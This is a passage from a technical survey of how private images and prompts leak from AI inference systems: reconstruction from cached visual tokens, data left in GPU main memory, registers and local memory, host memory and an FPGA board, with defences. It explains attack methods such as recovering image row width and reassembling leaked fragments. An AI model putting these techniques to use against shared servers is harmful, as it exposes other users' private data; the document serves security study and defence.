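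Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, measured how much text survives in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with an encoder. They trained a small classifier to identify the character at a given position from the encoder's output there. It was right 82% of the time when the page had 3,796 tokens, 40% with 1,024, 22% with 400 and 11% with 144, compared with about 9% by chance. The projector reduced accuracy from 84% to 76% for digits and from 56% to 41% for letters.

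Qwen3-VL had only 60 tokens per picture in the power-line test, and apparently about as many for the code pages. The coarse grid may therefore explain its failure better than the encoder does. But a coarse grid can't explain InternVL's result, since it yielded no complete code even though it had 256 tokens to Fuyu's 144. The encoder does seem to make the text harder to recover, at least for a decoder trained on 192 pages.

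Attackers with more training data have recovered pictures from models with encoders. In *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which several people's computers each run some of a model's layers. A participant can send their own pictures through the network and record what arrives at their computer, without knowing the other layers' weights. The researchers trained their attack on 50,000 image-text pairs, which they estimate would cost less than $20 to process.

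They could then reconstruct other people's pictures at 64 × 64 pixels. For photographs from an image-captioning collection, SSIM was 0.81 from the visual tokens of Gemma 3, which has an encoder, and 0.58 from those of Qwen 2.5 VL. A finer grid also helped here. When Luo and colleagues enlarged the same small face pictures so that Qwen 2.5 VL used 324 tokens instead of 4, the average pixel error fell from 0.115 to 0.063.

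Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Hidden*, attacked Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5, two of the model families that had resisted the code-reading attack. They assumed the attacker knows the weights of the layers before the split and sees the output of a layer about two-thirds of the way through the language model. They used a decoder trained on 36,468 face photographs to produce a first reconstruction, then adjusted it to match the observed output more closely. SSIM was 0.63 for Qwen3-VL and 0.64 for LLaVA-1.5, but 0.48 and 0.45 for varied everyday photographs.

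A separate classifier identified attributes such as smiling or glasses in these face reconstructions with 87% to 89% accuracy, compared with 94% in the originals. These figures overstate how much the reconstructions reveal, because some of the ten attributes, such as moustaches, are rare, and always answering "no" for those would usually be right.

Neither study tested whether text inside the pictures was readable. Luo and colleagues' reconstructions were too small for most text. In Jin and colleagues' attack, the adjustments reduced the mismatch with the observed numbers by more than half but barely sharpened the edges. Pictures with different fine details apparently produce almost the same numbers at that depth, which would make small print difficult to recover. The evidence suggests that an encoder partly protects text against this kind of attack but protects faces and scenes much less.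 No one has yet tested how much text a well-trained decoder could recover from a fine grid of encoder tokens.

### Pooling and other defences

Zhou and colleagues tested three defences on Gemma4's tokens, retraining the attack against each. Without a defence, 21 of 24 codes were readable in the recovered images. Adding random noise with a standard deviation one tenth that of the tokens left 18 readable, and storing each number in 3 bits left 19. No codes were readable after spatial pooling to a 6 × 11 grid.

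The team tried only one fairly low noise level, so the result doesn't rule out noise as a defense. Each token spreads a patch over 3,840 numbers, so small random errors largely average out. Much stronger noise would eventually hide the codes, but it is unknown how much accuracy the model would lose.

How much pooling reduces accuracy is also unknown, since Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how well Gemma4 answers questions with pooled tokens. Rangapur and colleagues' results suggest that the loss could be severe for documents. They gave the same trained model fewer tokens per page by shrinking the page image, which differs from pooling but also makes the grid coarser. With 1,240 tokens, the model passed 92.3% of tests on long passages of tiny text. It passed 36.9% with 532 tokens and 7.9% with 266.

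This is hard to avoid, because a model can only read an access code if its tokens contain it. Pooling therefore makes most sense for copies that the model won't use again, such as those in debugging logs. It also leaves the general layout visible, since the edge correlation was still 0.31 after pooling. Luo and colleagues warn that reducing the number of tokens does little against their second attack, which uses an image generator to recover the general content of a picture.

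Another approach is to keep the tokens but remove detail that the task doesn't need. *TrustCLIP* (Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network after the encoder and trains it to preserve accuracy while making an image generator's reconstructions worse. Classification accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the unprotected model's, and a measure of visual difference between the reconstructions and the originals rose 2.5-fold, even with an attacker retrained on the protected features. But the network works by suppressing fine detail, so it would probably be a poor choice for reading small print.

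*Don't Send What You Don't Need* (2026) proposes dropping tokens irrelevant to the user's question before they leave the device. This could hide a bystander in the background of a photograph, but it can't hide the code if the user's question is about it.

A server can also protect the cache without changing what the tokens contain. Zhou and colleagues recommend treating visual tokens as sensitive data, with the same limits on access and storage time as the model's answers. Keeping each user's cache separate blocks the guessing attack described in *CachePrune*. However, the server then reuses less data, needs more memory and loses much of the speed that sharing provides. Separate caches also don't protect against someone who can read the server's storage.

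*KV-Cloak*, proposed alongside the attacks on text prompts, defends against them by scrambling the stored keys and values with a reversible matrix transformation. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that it reduced reconstructions to random noise, with negligible loss of accuracy and little extra computation. Scrambling suits a cache better than pooling does, because the server can undo it and the model loses no detail. It is not yet known whether KV-Cloak would withstand a decoder trained on scrambled image caches.

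## Whole images left in graphics-card memory after a program closes

A graphics card's main memory can hold an image's pixels, whereas recovering an image from cached tokens takes a trained decoder because they describe it only indirectly. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2017) read data that closed programs had left in this memory and found photographs, lines of text from PDF documents and parts of a Gmail inbox. They needed no model weights, queries or auxiliary data because they were not inverting a model.

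In *Stealing Webpages Rendered on Your Browser by Exploiting GPU Vulnerabilities*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014) had already shown that widely used NVIDIA and AMD cards gave programs memory that still held other programs' data. Chromium and Firefox left images of web pages in this memory. The researchers identified pages with up to 95.4% accuracy by comparing the leftover pixel sequences and colours with those of known pages, without reconstructing the pages themselves. This works only for pages the attacker has examined beforehand, so it would not reveal a private photograph.

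### Why the pixels stayed readable

The operating system cleared main memory but not a graphics card's own memory. In the 2017 tests, the card's driver (the software that controls it) didn't clear freed memory either, so the next program could read the old contents.

The attacker in the 2017 paper either has an account without administrator rights on a computer that the victim also uses, perhaps in a university lab or an office, or rents a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others) on a server with a graphics card. In both cases, the attacker has to read the memory before other programs overwrite it.

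### How neighbouring rows reveal the width

An image file records the picture's width and height. Once a program has decoded the file, the card's memory may hold only a long run of pixel values surrounded by unrelated data. Without the width, nobody can tell where one row ends and the next begins.

The pixels themselves give it away, because neighbouring rows of a photograph usually look alike. Take an invented picture with 20 grey pixels, where higher numbers are brighter. Memory stores them as 1 1 8 3 1 1 2 8 3 1 1 2 9 3 1 1 2 9 4 1. Here are the same numbers cut into rows of four and rows of five:

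| Rows of four | Rows of five |
|---|---|
| 1 1 8 3 | 1 1 8 3 1 |
| 1 1 2 8 | 1 2 8 3 1 |
| 3 1 1 2 | 1 2 9 3 1 |
| 9 3 1 1 | 1 2 9 4 1 |
| 2 9 4 1 | |

The 8s and 9s line up as a bright vertical bar in rows of five but drift sideways in rows of four. The average difference between each number and the one directly below it is 0.2 for rows of five, 2.8 for rows of four and 3.2 for rows of six. Rows of ten also give a low average, 0.4, because each number then sits above the one two rows below it in the real picture. Rows two apart are less alike than adjacent rows, so five is still the best answer.

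Zhou and colleagues looked for the same repetition with a Fourier transform, which finds regular cycles in a signal. They also had to deal with unrelated data in front of the picture, which shifts every row sideways so that the picture's right edge wraps round to the left. Neighbouring columns resemble each other too, except where the two edges meet, and that break shows where the rows start.

This is a much weaker assumption than the image priors used in model inversion. It helps to arrange the pixels but doesn't supply any of them, so every pixel in the recovered picture came from memory. The method fails on pictures that look like static or contain a single colour, but these rarely reveal anything private.

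### The test with 29 photographs

For the main test, the team wrote a small program that loaded 29 photographs into the card's memory and closed without erasing them. The photographs came from INRIA Holidays, a public computer-vision research collection. The attack recovered all 29 at each of five sizes, from 1,024 × 768 pixels down to 64 × 48. At each size, it also found between 7 and 28 pictures that the test program had never loaded, presumably from other software running on the machine.

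The team then added random noise to the photographs before loading them. The noise makes neighbouring rows less alike. Brightness is measured on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Photographs recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 of 29 |
| 5 | 29 of 29 |
| 10 | 28 of 29 |
| 20 | 26 of 29 |
| 30 | 25 of 29 |
| 40 | 23 of 29 |

The six failures offer little reassurance because people could barely recognise the pictures at the heaviest noise level anyway. The attack still recovered all 29 pictures when brightness or contrast was raised or lowered by 80%, probably because such changes affect every row in much the same way.

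A third test used two virtual machines that took turns with one AMD card. The victim's machine loaded the photographs and shut down, then the attacker's machine started and read the card's memory. The attack recovered 25 photographs in full and two in part, and missed two. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses to the longer delay, since switching machines gives other data time to overwrite the pictures. They used their own server instead of a commercial cloud to avoid exposing real customers' data, so the result shows that the card didn't clear its memory between virtual machines, but not that any cloud provider had failed to clear it.

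The test program made things easy for the attacker. It stored each photograph in one piece and closed immediately. Ordinary applications are messier.

### Fragments from browsers and documents

Chrome divides a web page into tiles and draws some of them with the graphics card. After the team opened a Gmail account and closed the browser, the attack recovered 113 images, the largest with about 512,000 pixels. Some were meaningless scraps, such as the borders of boxes. Others showed the account's email address, the address bar, and the senders and opening words of messages. Software that detects text and faces narrowed the 113 images to 31, including all those from the tab, address bar and inbox.

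Chrome left similar fragments from YouTube, Yahoo, Facebook and Twitter. Much of the text and most of the faces came from advertisements, but the team also found Facebook posts and, in a test with online banking, an account balance and a credit card number. Firefox left a larger and more complete piece of the Gmail page. Adobe Reader left strips of text and parts of figures, including some from pages that were not on the screen.

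In January 2016, news sites reported that a user named Andersen had come across the same problem by accident. A Chrome incognito window that Andersen had closed reappeared on the screen when the game Diablo III started. Andersen then wrote a program to search the card's memory and recovered a "pixel perfect" copy of a Reddit page closed a few minutes earlier on another user account, according to BetaNews' *Nvidia GPU driver bug could expose your Chrome Incognito porn browsing*. NVIDIA blamed Apple's operating system for the leak. Google replied that incognito mode was not meant to protect people from other users of the same computer, according to Silicon UK's *Incognito Bug Reveals All Your Private Browsing Secrets*. The case is useful evidence because nobody had designed the victim's software to make recovery easy.

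### What carries over to a vision model

Zhou and colleagues did not test a vision model. Their closest test used Matlab, a scientific computing program, which copied a picture to an NVIDIA card as an array of numbers for processing. Matlab left the picture on the card in several pieces, which the team could reassemble. The result was flipped along its diagonal because Matlab stores pictures column by column.

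A vision model's software also copies the input image to the card before computing anything. If the card doesn't clear freed memory, the image can stay there as Matlab's picture did, regardless of what the model computes from it. The image's small size wouldn't protect it, since the attack worked on pictures far smaller than the 224 × 224 pixels that ResNet-50 takes. But an attacker would get only the reduced and cropped version of the photograph that was given to the model.

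A model's input would be in a different format, though. The attack recognises picture data partly from the transparency value stored with each pixel, which a model's input normally lacks. PyTorch also stores red, green and blue as three separate grids of normalised decimal numbers by default. The rows would still resemble one another, but the 2017 results don't show how often the attack would work on such data. A related test suggests that an unusual format is not reliable protection. The image editor GIMP left one picture in a format the attack wasn't designed for. The recovered picture was covered in stripes, but the team could still make it recognisable, although the colours were wrong.

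Timing matters more. The test program closed as soon as it had loaded its photographs, whereas a vision model goes on to compute features, which may overwrite the input. An inference server may also run for weeks, reusing the same memory for successive customers' images, and other programs can't receive that memory until the server releases it. The most exposed inputs are therefore probably the last few before a program closes, or possibly every input if the software restarts for each job.

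In the forum thread *What are the initialised values of numba.cuda.device_array()?*, a developer explains that the driver is believed to clear new memory for security, but that a program's own memory pool can hand out blocks with their old contents. A long-running server could therefore process one customer's request in a block that still holds another customer's image. This is harmless if the server writes new data to the block before reading it, but a programming error could expose the old image.

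### Whether current drivers clear the memory

The drivers in the 2017 tests are now over a decade old, and both companies' software has changed since.

NVIDIA's driver now appears to clear memory when a program frees it. According to a comment in a copy of its source code hosted by DragonFly BSD, this is the default for the GK110 chip, from about 2012, and all later chips. An administrator can switch it off. In another forum thread, *CUDA contexts*, a developer reports testing this on an NVIDIA V100. One program filled 31 gigabytes of the card's memory with a known value and closed, and a second program found no trace of that value. But the developer couldn't point to any documented guarantee that memory is cleared.

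This seems to conflict with the Matlab result, because the NVIDIA card in that test, a GTX 750, kept the picture despite having a newer chip than GK110. The former NVIDIA employee quoted in the opening section also dated the clearing to before 2014. Perhaps early versions covered fewer cards, or fewer of the ways a program can release memory. The source comment doesn't include the driver version that introduced the default.

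AMD's recent history is better documented because its Linux driver is developed in public. Deucher's change *drm/amdgpu*, backported to Linux 6.10, made the driver always clear memory before giving it to graphics programs. According to the accompanying note, this makes requests for memory slower. A bug report, *drm_buddy clear page tracking sometimes returns non-zeroed pages*, shows that the driver still sometimes supplied memory it had wrongly recorded as zeroed, which caused display errors and crashes in games. The memory in that report contained one repeated value, so the report isn't evidence that anyone's data leaked.

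Programs that use an AMD card for computing, including most machine-learning software, request memory through a separate part of the driver. *CVE-2026-46229 Detail* (2026), an entry in NVD's public database of security flaws, describes a flaw that let this part supply memory containing old data until a fix in May 2026. That part already wiped memory on release, so the flaw probably exposed much less than the one in 2017. The old data mentioned in the entry came from page tables, which the driver uses to track where things are stored. Machines with older kernels don't have the fix.

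On an up-to-date Linux system, a program probably can't read an image that another program left in the main memory of an NVIDIA or AMD card. The evidence is source code and informal tests, so I would not treat this as a guarantee. Some operators don't rely on it either. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) states that GPUs do not clear their memory between users. The shared computing centre it describes gives each GPU to one user at a time and runs the vendor's clearing steps after every job.

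With virtual machines, clearing the memory depends more on the cloud provider. Zhou and colleagues recommended that the software managing the virtual machines clear the whole card each time it switches between them, which should add little delay because switching is already slow. According to an NVIDIA guide, a full reset in the company's confidential-computing mode "resets and scrubs the GPU". A customer who rents an ordinary card has to trust the provider to do something similar.

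### The cost of clearing and other defences

The main objection to clearing all of a card's memory was that it took too long. Fang, Doroslovački and Venkataramani (2019), in *EraseMe*, cite earlier measurements of 20 to 80 seconds to clear a card's main memory, and propose clearing only the parts that hold the most information. They could still read documents left on an AMD card at the time. The earlier measurements now look very pessimistic, since NVIDIA's software seems to have cleared 16 gigabytes in under half a second in the forum timings described in the opening section. Even older cards could write gigabytes per second, so the early measurements probably reflect a slow method of clearing. A server can also avoid the delay by keeping its memory until it closes.

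Zhou and colleagues suggested two defences that don't depend on the driver. Programs could erase sensitive data before closing, although developers of large applications would struggle to find every copy. Programs could instead store pixels in a scrambled order, so that neighbouring rows no longer look alike. This suits a vision model badly because its first layer has to compare neighbouring pixels. The software would have to unscramble the pixels on the card, which would create another copy to erase.

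### Copies in the computer's ordinary memory

Clearing the graphics card's memory does not remove copies that the same software leaves in the computer's main memory, or *host memory*. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) measured how much text remains there when people run language models on their own computers, in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*. They put a unique random marker in each prompt and searched the server program's memory for it after the model had answered.

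When the model ran on the main processor, each prompt left 13 or 14 readable copies. After 12 users took turns on one server, the researchers could recover text from 11 of them. They traced the copies to ordinary steps such as unpacking the request and inserting the prompt into a chat template. The program freed the memory holding each copy without erasing it, so the text remained until something overwrote it.

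Moving part of the work to a graphics card still left markers in host memory. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B, Ibrahim and colleagues found nine markers there after one request and 16 after two more. In a separate measurement, the first nine were still there after ten idle seconds. This is expected because the main processor still handles the text before the card receives anything. The test didn't cover models that run entirely on the card, but their prompts would normally pass through the same steps.

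The attacker needs more access than in the 2017 paper. Ibrahim and colleagues assume a malicious program, such as an editor plug-in, running under the same user account as the server. They examined the server's memory while the server was still running. After the server closed, they found no markers in the memory regions they searched. They did not check whether the physical memory was blank, but an operating system normally clears memory before another program can read it.

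Erasing every copy was difficult. A modified server that erased some of them reduced the number left by the 12 users from 110 to 78, and the readable text from about 10.8 to 3.4 megabytes, but text from 11 of the 12 users was still recoverable. Copies remained because the server made them in more places than the patch covered. Erasing the KV cache changed response times by less than 0.6%. Closing the server would have been more effective, but it doesn't remove copies on disk. LM Studio, a popular application for running models locally, wrote prompts to a log file under its default settings, and the researchers could still read them days later.

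The study covered only text prompts. Servers for vision-language models often receive images in the same kind of request, so they may well leave copies of them in the same way. Such a copy could be the complete uploaded file, including the detail that preprocessing removes before the image reaches the graphics card.

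## Fragments left in graphics-card registers and local memory

A GPU usually copies small pieces of data from its main memory into faster stores inside the chip, works on them there, and writes the results back. On 16 January 2024, two teams reported that GPUs from several companies didn't clear these inner stores between programs. In *Whispering Pixels*, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) recovered part of what a small vision network had computed from an image. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a disclosure by the security company Trail of Bits, showed how to reconstruct a chatbot's answers but did not recover images.

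### Small stores that programs take turns using

The smallest stores are *registers*, each holding one number that the GPU is using. A GPU runs thousands of copies of the same short program, called threads, side by side, and each thread has its own registers. A thread can use up to 128 registers on the Apple chips that Pustelnik and colleagues tested and up to 256 on the Qualcomm chip. *Local memory* is larger, usually 16 to 64 kilobytes per core, and is shared by threads working together on that core. Programmers use it for data that many threads need repeatedly, such as a block of a layer's weights.

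Data don't stay in registers or local memory for long, because software typically runs a network as a series of short GPU programs, about one per layer, and each can overwrite what the last one left. The data are also scattered, because the GPU divides a layer's work among its cores and its built-in software assigns each part to a core and a set of physical registers. An attacker who reads the leftover data therefore gets numbers without knowing where in the layer they belong.

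Registers and local memory are in one respect more exposed than the card's main memory. An inference server can keep its main memory for as long as it runs, but it gives up its registers and local memory each time one of its short GPU programs ends. If an attacker's program runs next on the same core, it can read what is left there while the server is still analysing the image. The attacker needs only an ordinary app or user account that can run GPU programs on the same machine.

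### Why a first layer's output looks like the picture

Pustelnik and his co-authors built a network with four layers: a convolution, a step that sets negative numbers to zero, a step that shrinks the maps, and a final layer that produces the answer. It took images of 28 × 28 pixels. The first layer applied eight filters, and each produced a map of 576 values. That is 24 × 24, the size that a 5 × 5 filter gives when it stays inside the image. The value at row i and column j of such a map is

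y(i, j) = b + Σ_a Σ_c w(a, c) x(i + a, j + c),

where x is the image, w holds the filter's 25 weights, b is a constant, and a and c run from 0 to 4.

Each value depends only on a small square of pixels at the same place in the image, so shapes stay where they were. If all 25 weights are equal, the map is a blurred copy of the picture. Other filters compare neighbouring pixels and produce something closer to a line drawing. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right turns the row 0 0 9 9 9 0 0 into 0 9 0 0 −9 0, which marks both edges of the bright bar. The row 50 50 59 59 59 50 50 would give the same output, so this filter loses the overall brightness.

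### What the vision test recovered

The flaw behaved differently on each company's chips:

| GPU | What an attacker could read | Result on the vision network |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm Adreno 618, in a Samsung phone | Any leftover register, in a predictable place | 256 consecutive values from one map |
| NVIDIA RTX 2070 | Only values that a program had also written to memory | Separate runs of 16 values |
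| Apple M1 and A11 | Any leftover register, in no predictable order | None reported |

The restriction on the NVIDIA card protects a neural network less than it seems to. PyTorch and a smaller library, tinygrad, run each layer as a separate program, so every layer has to write its output to memory for the next one to use.

On that card, the attacker could read 16 of every 32 values, or at most half of a map. When a map's rows were 24 values wide, each run of 16 overlapped the next by eight columns. Pustelnik and colleagues arranged the runs so that the overlapping parts matched as closely as possible. Like the 2017 attack on main memory, this method relies on neighbouring rows looking alike.

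In the Qualcomm result, the 256 values came out in order after a single run of the network, so there was no such puzzle to solve. The paper reports that they make up 44.4% of a first-layer output, meaning one map, not a photograph. The layer produced eight maps, so the values are less than 6% of its total output.

The 256 values also fill fewer than 11 of the map's 24 rows. Those rows depend on only about 15 of the image's 28 rows, so the values contain no information about the rest of the image. The part they cover has about 410 pixels, so many different sets of pixels would produce the same 256 values. Feature inversion can fill such gaps with an image prior, but Pustelnik and colleagues did not try to reconstruct the image from the map.

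Their evidence is a set of example pictures. The Qualcomm example clearly shows parts of the original map, slightly altered because the attack read an intermediate result. They don't report how many images they tried, how closely the recovered images matched the originals, or whether anyone could recognise the subject. They also wrote the network's software themselves and gave the attacker's program the same thread layout as the victim's.

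A realistic model would probably be harder to attack. Each of ResNet-50's 64 first-layer maps has 12,544 values, so 256 values would be about 2% of one map. A larger model occupies more threads, which might leave more data to read, but the attacker would then have to put many more fragments in order.

The same flaw exposes pictures that an app displays. Phone GPUs draw a window in small tiles, and the finished colours pass through registers. Pustelnik and colleagues collected leftover tiles from another app's window and reassembled them with an existing jigsaw-puzzle algorithm that can handle up to 30,000 pieces. The result was greyscale because they couldn't tell which leftover number belonged to which colour. An app normally needs the user's permission to record the screen, but this method works without it. If a photo app shows a private picture before classifying it, displaying the picture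 may well leak more than running the network does.

### Why text is easier to recover

Both teams did much better with language models. Pustelnik and colleagues attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the NVIDIA card. The model first turns each token of text into a list of 768 numbers that depends only on the token and its position. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, there are about 51 million possible lists, which an attacker can calculate in advance. A run of 16 leaked numbers was enough to identify the right list. Pustelnik and colleagues report that this never gave a wrong or missing token.

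Nobody could make such a table for pictures, because even a 5 × 5 square of grey pixels with 256 brightness levels has 2^200 possible versions. A leaked feature value narrows down what the square looked like, whereas a leaked run of numbers representing text can identify the exact token.

Trail of Bits' attack read local memory instead of registers. Its main test used an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 cores with 64 kilobytes of local memory each. The attacker's program could read all of this memory, about 5.5 megabytes, each time it ran. The victim was using a chatbot with 33 layers, so one read per layer gave the attacker about 181 megabytes for each query.

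Most of this data was too incomplete to use directly, because the weights and inputs of a single layer can take up hundreds of megabytes. But the attacker could use the leaked weights to identify which open model the victim was running, then download a complete copy. The input to the chatbot's last layer was only about 4 kilobytes, so all of it fit in local memory. The attacker could combine this input with the downloaded weights to compute the next token of the answer.

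The reconstructed text had some repeated, missing or wrong tokens. In one example, "Facebook" appeared in place of another word in an answer that also named Google and Amazon. The meaning was still clear, though Trail of Bits doesn't give an error rate. The team had replaced one part of the chatbot's software with a more typical version, which made the demonstration simpler. They say the original could be attacked with more complicated mathematics.

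Local memory has enough room for an image, since ResNet-50's input takes up about 0.6 megabytes at full precision and the AMD card has 5.5 megabytes of local memory. The convolutions in vision models also use local memory heavily, according to Tyler Sorensen, who discovered the flaw, in a statement published by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. An attacker might therefore find pieces of an image or its features there. But the pieces would be mixed with weights and spread over dozens of cores, and Trail of Bits did not test whether anyone could reassemble them. The shortcut through the last layer wouldn't help, because that layer's input in ResNet-50 is 2,048 averaged numbers, which would reveal the model's answer but much less about the picture.

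### Which GPUs were affected

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), the paper version of the disclosure, lists the devices tested for the local-memory flaw. The table shows the results alongside what is known about registers.

| Company | Uncleared registers | Uncleared local memory |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Found on A11 and M1 | Found on A12, A14 and M2 |
| Qualcomm | Found on Adreno 618 | Found on Snapdragon 835 and 8 Gen 2 |
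| AMD | Acknowledged by AMD | Found on RX 6700 XT, RX 7900 XT and Ryzen 7 5700G |
| NVIDIA | Found on RTX 2070 | Not found on RTX 4070 |
| Imagination | Acknowledged by Imagination | Found by Google on some chips |
| Intel | Not tested | Not found |
| Arm | Not tested | Not found |

The NVIDIA card returned only zeros in the local-memory test, and NVIDIA told CERT/CC that its products were not affected. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that earlier research on leaks from NVIDIA's cards had already made the company aware of the problem. The RTX 2070's registers still leaked data, so a GPU that clears one type of memory may still leave data in another.

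The Arm devices returned some leftover numbers, but Arm concluded that they came from the test program's own earlier work. Imagination's entries are less certain. Sorensen and Khlaaf saw only zeros on the one Imagination chip they tested, and Google found the flaw on others. Imagination Technologies covers the register leak in a separate notice, *GPU Register value contents leaked from secure workloads to non-secure world*.

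Trail of Bits observed the local-memory flaw on Linux servers with several users, and on Windows and Mac desktops. The flaw also occurred between Docker containers, which many companies use to keep programs apart on one server. Large cloud providers are probably less exposed, because they usually give each customer a whole GPU or a physically separate part of one. Trail of Bits could not confirm this, because providers publish little about how they share GPUs.

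On phones, the attacker's app could not use the GPU in the background, so it had to run side by side with the victim's app, or the user had to switch quickly from one to the other. Neither flaw seems exploitable from a web page, because browsers fill registers and local memory with zeros before a page's program can read them.

### Fixes that users have to install or switch on

Apple fixed the local-memory flaw in its A17 and M3 chips, which came out in late 2023. One older iPad also appeared to be fixed when Trail of Bits retested it in January 2024, but an M2 MacBook Air was not. The technology news site 9to5Mac reported that Apple had confirmed the iPhone 12 and the M2 MacBook were still vulnerable.

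Qualcomm released new firmware for some of its chips in time for the disclosure, and Imagination had sent its customers a corrected driver in December 2023. Phone owners still had to wait for their phone's manufacturer to pass on such updates, and older phones may never have received them. Microsoft told CERT/CC that it considered the behaviour "by design" and closed the case.

AMD's notice on local memory, *GPU Memory Leaks*, describes a new operating mode that makes programs take turns and clears the inner stores between them. This is apparently the process isolation mentioned in the opening section. An administrator has to switch the mode on, so an AMD card with the latest driver may still leak if nobody has changed the default setting.

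In *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, AMD offers the same mode as a defence against the attack in *Whispering Pixels*, although Pustelnik and colleagues had not tested any AMD chips. The first update came in May 2024. The update that separates virtual machines on the MI210 data-centre card followed in June 2025, and those for AMD's embedded processors came at the end of January 2026, two years after the disclosure. For some older cards, AMD only tells Linux users to contact the supplier of their version of Linux.

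Less is known about registers on other companies' chips. Pustelnik and colleagues told Apple and NVIDIA about the flaw in July 2023 and Qualcomm in August. All three reproduced it and said they were working on fixes. NVIDIA and Qualcomm don't seem to have published notices listing the products they have fixed, so owners of those GPUs can't easily check whether theirs are fixed.

### What clearing costs

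AMD gives no figures for the slowdown, but expects most of it to come from running programs one at a time, and says the effect depends on how many would otherwise have run together. Clearing the registers adds a smaller delay. The slowdown should therefore be small for someone who runs one model at a time and largest on busy shared servers, which most need the protection.

Clearing alone probably slows a GPU only a little. The RX 7900 XT has only 5.5 megabytes of local memory to erase, compared with gigabytes of main memory. The GPU would have to erase local memory far more often, after every short program instead of once when the software closes. But Trail of Bits found that NVIDIA's and Intel's GPUs already seemed to do this, and neither company's GPUs are known to be too slow to use.

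Local memory has to be cleared before another program can read it. Mesa, an open-source driver for AMD's cards, already erased local memory after each program, but it used a second program to do so, so a stranger's program could run between the two and read the data. Sorensen and Khlaaf therefore recommend that the GPU treat the calculation and the clearing as a single step that nothing can interrupt.

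Software developers can also overwrite the data with zeros at the end of each GPU program, but this is difficult in practice. The relevant code is usually deep inside a mathematics library that the developer didn't write. The compiler, which translates the code for the GPU, may also remove that step because nothing in the program uses the zeros afterwards. For registers, Pustelnik and colleagues found that the approach works on Apple's and Qualcomm's chips but not on NVIDIA's.

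They also propose having the operating system inspect every GPU program and reject any that reads a register before writing to it. This would stop the attack without changing the hardware, but someone would have to write a fast and reliable inspector for each type of chip. Changing the GPU's firmware to clear registers before each new program would be simpler, but only the manufacturer can do that.

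### An old Apple chip that still leaks

Apple's M1, one of the chips in the 2024 register study, still had the flaw in 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-49269* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, describes two apps that macOS should have isolated from each other on an M1 computer. One loaded a random 128-bit secret into the GPU's registers, and the other read it.

CIRCL (2026), a security-response centre in Luxembourg, republished the discoverer's account of a test on an M1 MacBook Air running macOS 26.3.1 with standard protections switched on. One app existed solely to put a 16-byte (128-bit) secret in the registers, and a second app tried to recover it. The second app recovered the exact secret in all 20 trials, with a new secret each time, and did not find it when the first app wasn't running. Guessing a 128-bit number correctly even once is practically impossible, so the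 leak is certainly real. But because the secret was so short and was put in the registers deliberately, the test gives little indication of how much of an image an attacker could collect.

MITRE marks the entry as disputed because Apple objected to it. Apple says that only "legacy hardware" is affected and that its current chips have a hardware fix, but it doesn't deny the leak. The hardware fix doesn't help people who still use an M1.

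How much this leak threatens private images depends on which processor runs the model. Pustelnik and colleagues found that Apple's own image-analysis software used the GPU on an iPhone X. On the M1 MacBook Air, it used the Neural Engine, a separate accelerator that their attack doesn't reach. The remaining risk on an M1 is therefore mostly to images that an app displays and to vision models that developers have chosen to run on the GPU.

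## An input image left in the memory of an FPGA board

Madabhushi and colleagues report a more complete leak on an FPGA board than the register leak on phone chips, which exposed less than 6% of what a small network's first layer had computed. After a ResNet-50 program had analysed a picture and closed, another user could still read the picture in the board's memory. This picture was the input to a common vision model running on the manufacturer's own software, whereas the 2017 attack on graphics cards recovered photographs that a test program had loaded.

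The team used a ZCU104, a development board from Xilinx, which AMD now owns. Its main chip combines an FPGA with a four-core Arm processor, which runs Linux set up with Xilinx's PetaLinux software. The team chose the ZCU104 because it is cheaper than the related boards that Amazon and Alibaba rent out in their clouds. Baidu's self-driving platform uses chips from the same family.

Madabhushi and colleagues present the experiment as an example of the unsupervised accelerator memory mentioned in the opening section, but the ZCU104 fits that description only loosely. The picture was in the program's *heap*, the memory a program requests as it runs, and PetaLinux managed that heap. The leftover copy is therefore more like the prompts Ibrahim and colleagues found in a computer's main memory than like the photographs on a graphics card.

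### Three weaknesses that worked together

A program uses its memory as one continuous run of positions, but the operating system stores the data in small blocks called *pages*. These are usually 4 kilobytes each and can be anywhere in the memory chips. The operating system keeps a *memory map* for each program that records where every page is. Normally, one user can't read the map of another user's program.

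This separation failed on the ZCU104. Xilinx's debugger, which developers use to inspect running programs, let one user see another user's programs and their memory maps. PetaLinux also didn't erase a program's memory when the program closed. The memory layout was predictable too, because the same model put its input in the same place on every run.

While the victim's program was running ResNet-50, the attacker noted which parts of the memory chips it was using, then read those parts directly after the program closed. The leftover data contained the model's name in plain text, and the attacker needed only to know how that model arranges its memory to find the picture. The attacker has to be logged in while the program is running, because the map showing which memory it uses disappears when it closes.

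An ordinary PC can also keep old data in memory until the operating system gives that memory to another program. Linux has a setting that erases memory as soon as a program releases it, but it is normally off. The leftover data does little harm on a PC, because ordinary users can't read memory that the system hasn't given them. The attacker on the ZCU104 read the memory before the system reassigned it, so that protection didn't apply.

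*Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (2024), a later paper that Madabhushi co-wrote, cites the experiment as showing that chips of this kind may not erase memory before reuse. That is more than the experiment showed, because no other program had been given the memory.

### Why a fixed layout makes inversion unnecessary

A program that runs the same code usually requests the same amounts of memory in the same order. Its data therefore tend to end up in the same arrangement each time, and anyone with a copy of the program can learn the arrangement by running it on a known picture. Here is an invented example with a picture of six pixels:

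| Run | Memory after the program closes |
|---|---|
| Attacker's practice run, with every pixel set to 5 | 7 0 2 5 5 5 5 5 5 1 |
| Victim's run | 7 0 2 3 8 8 3 9 8 4 |

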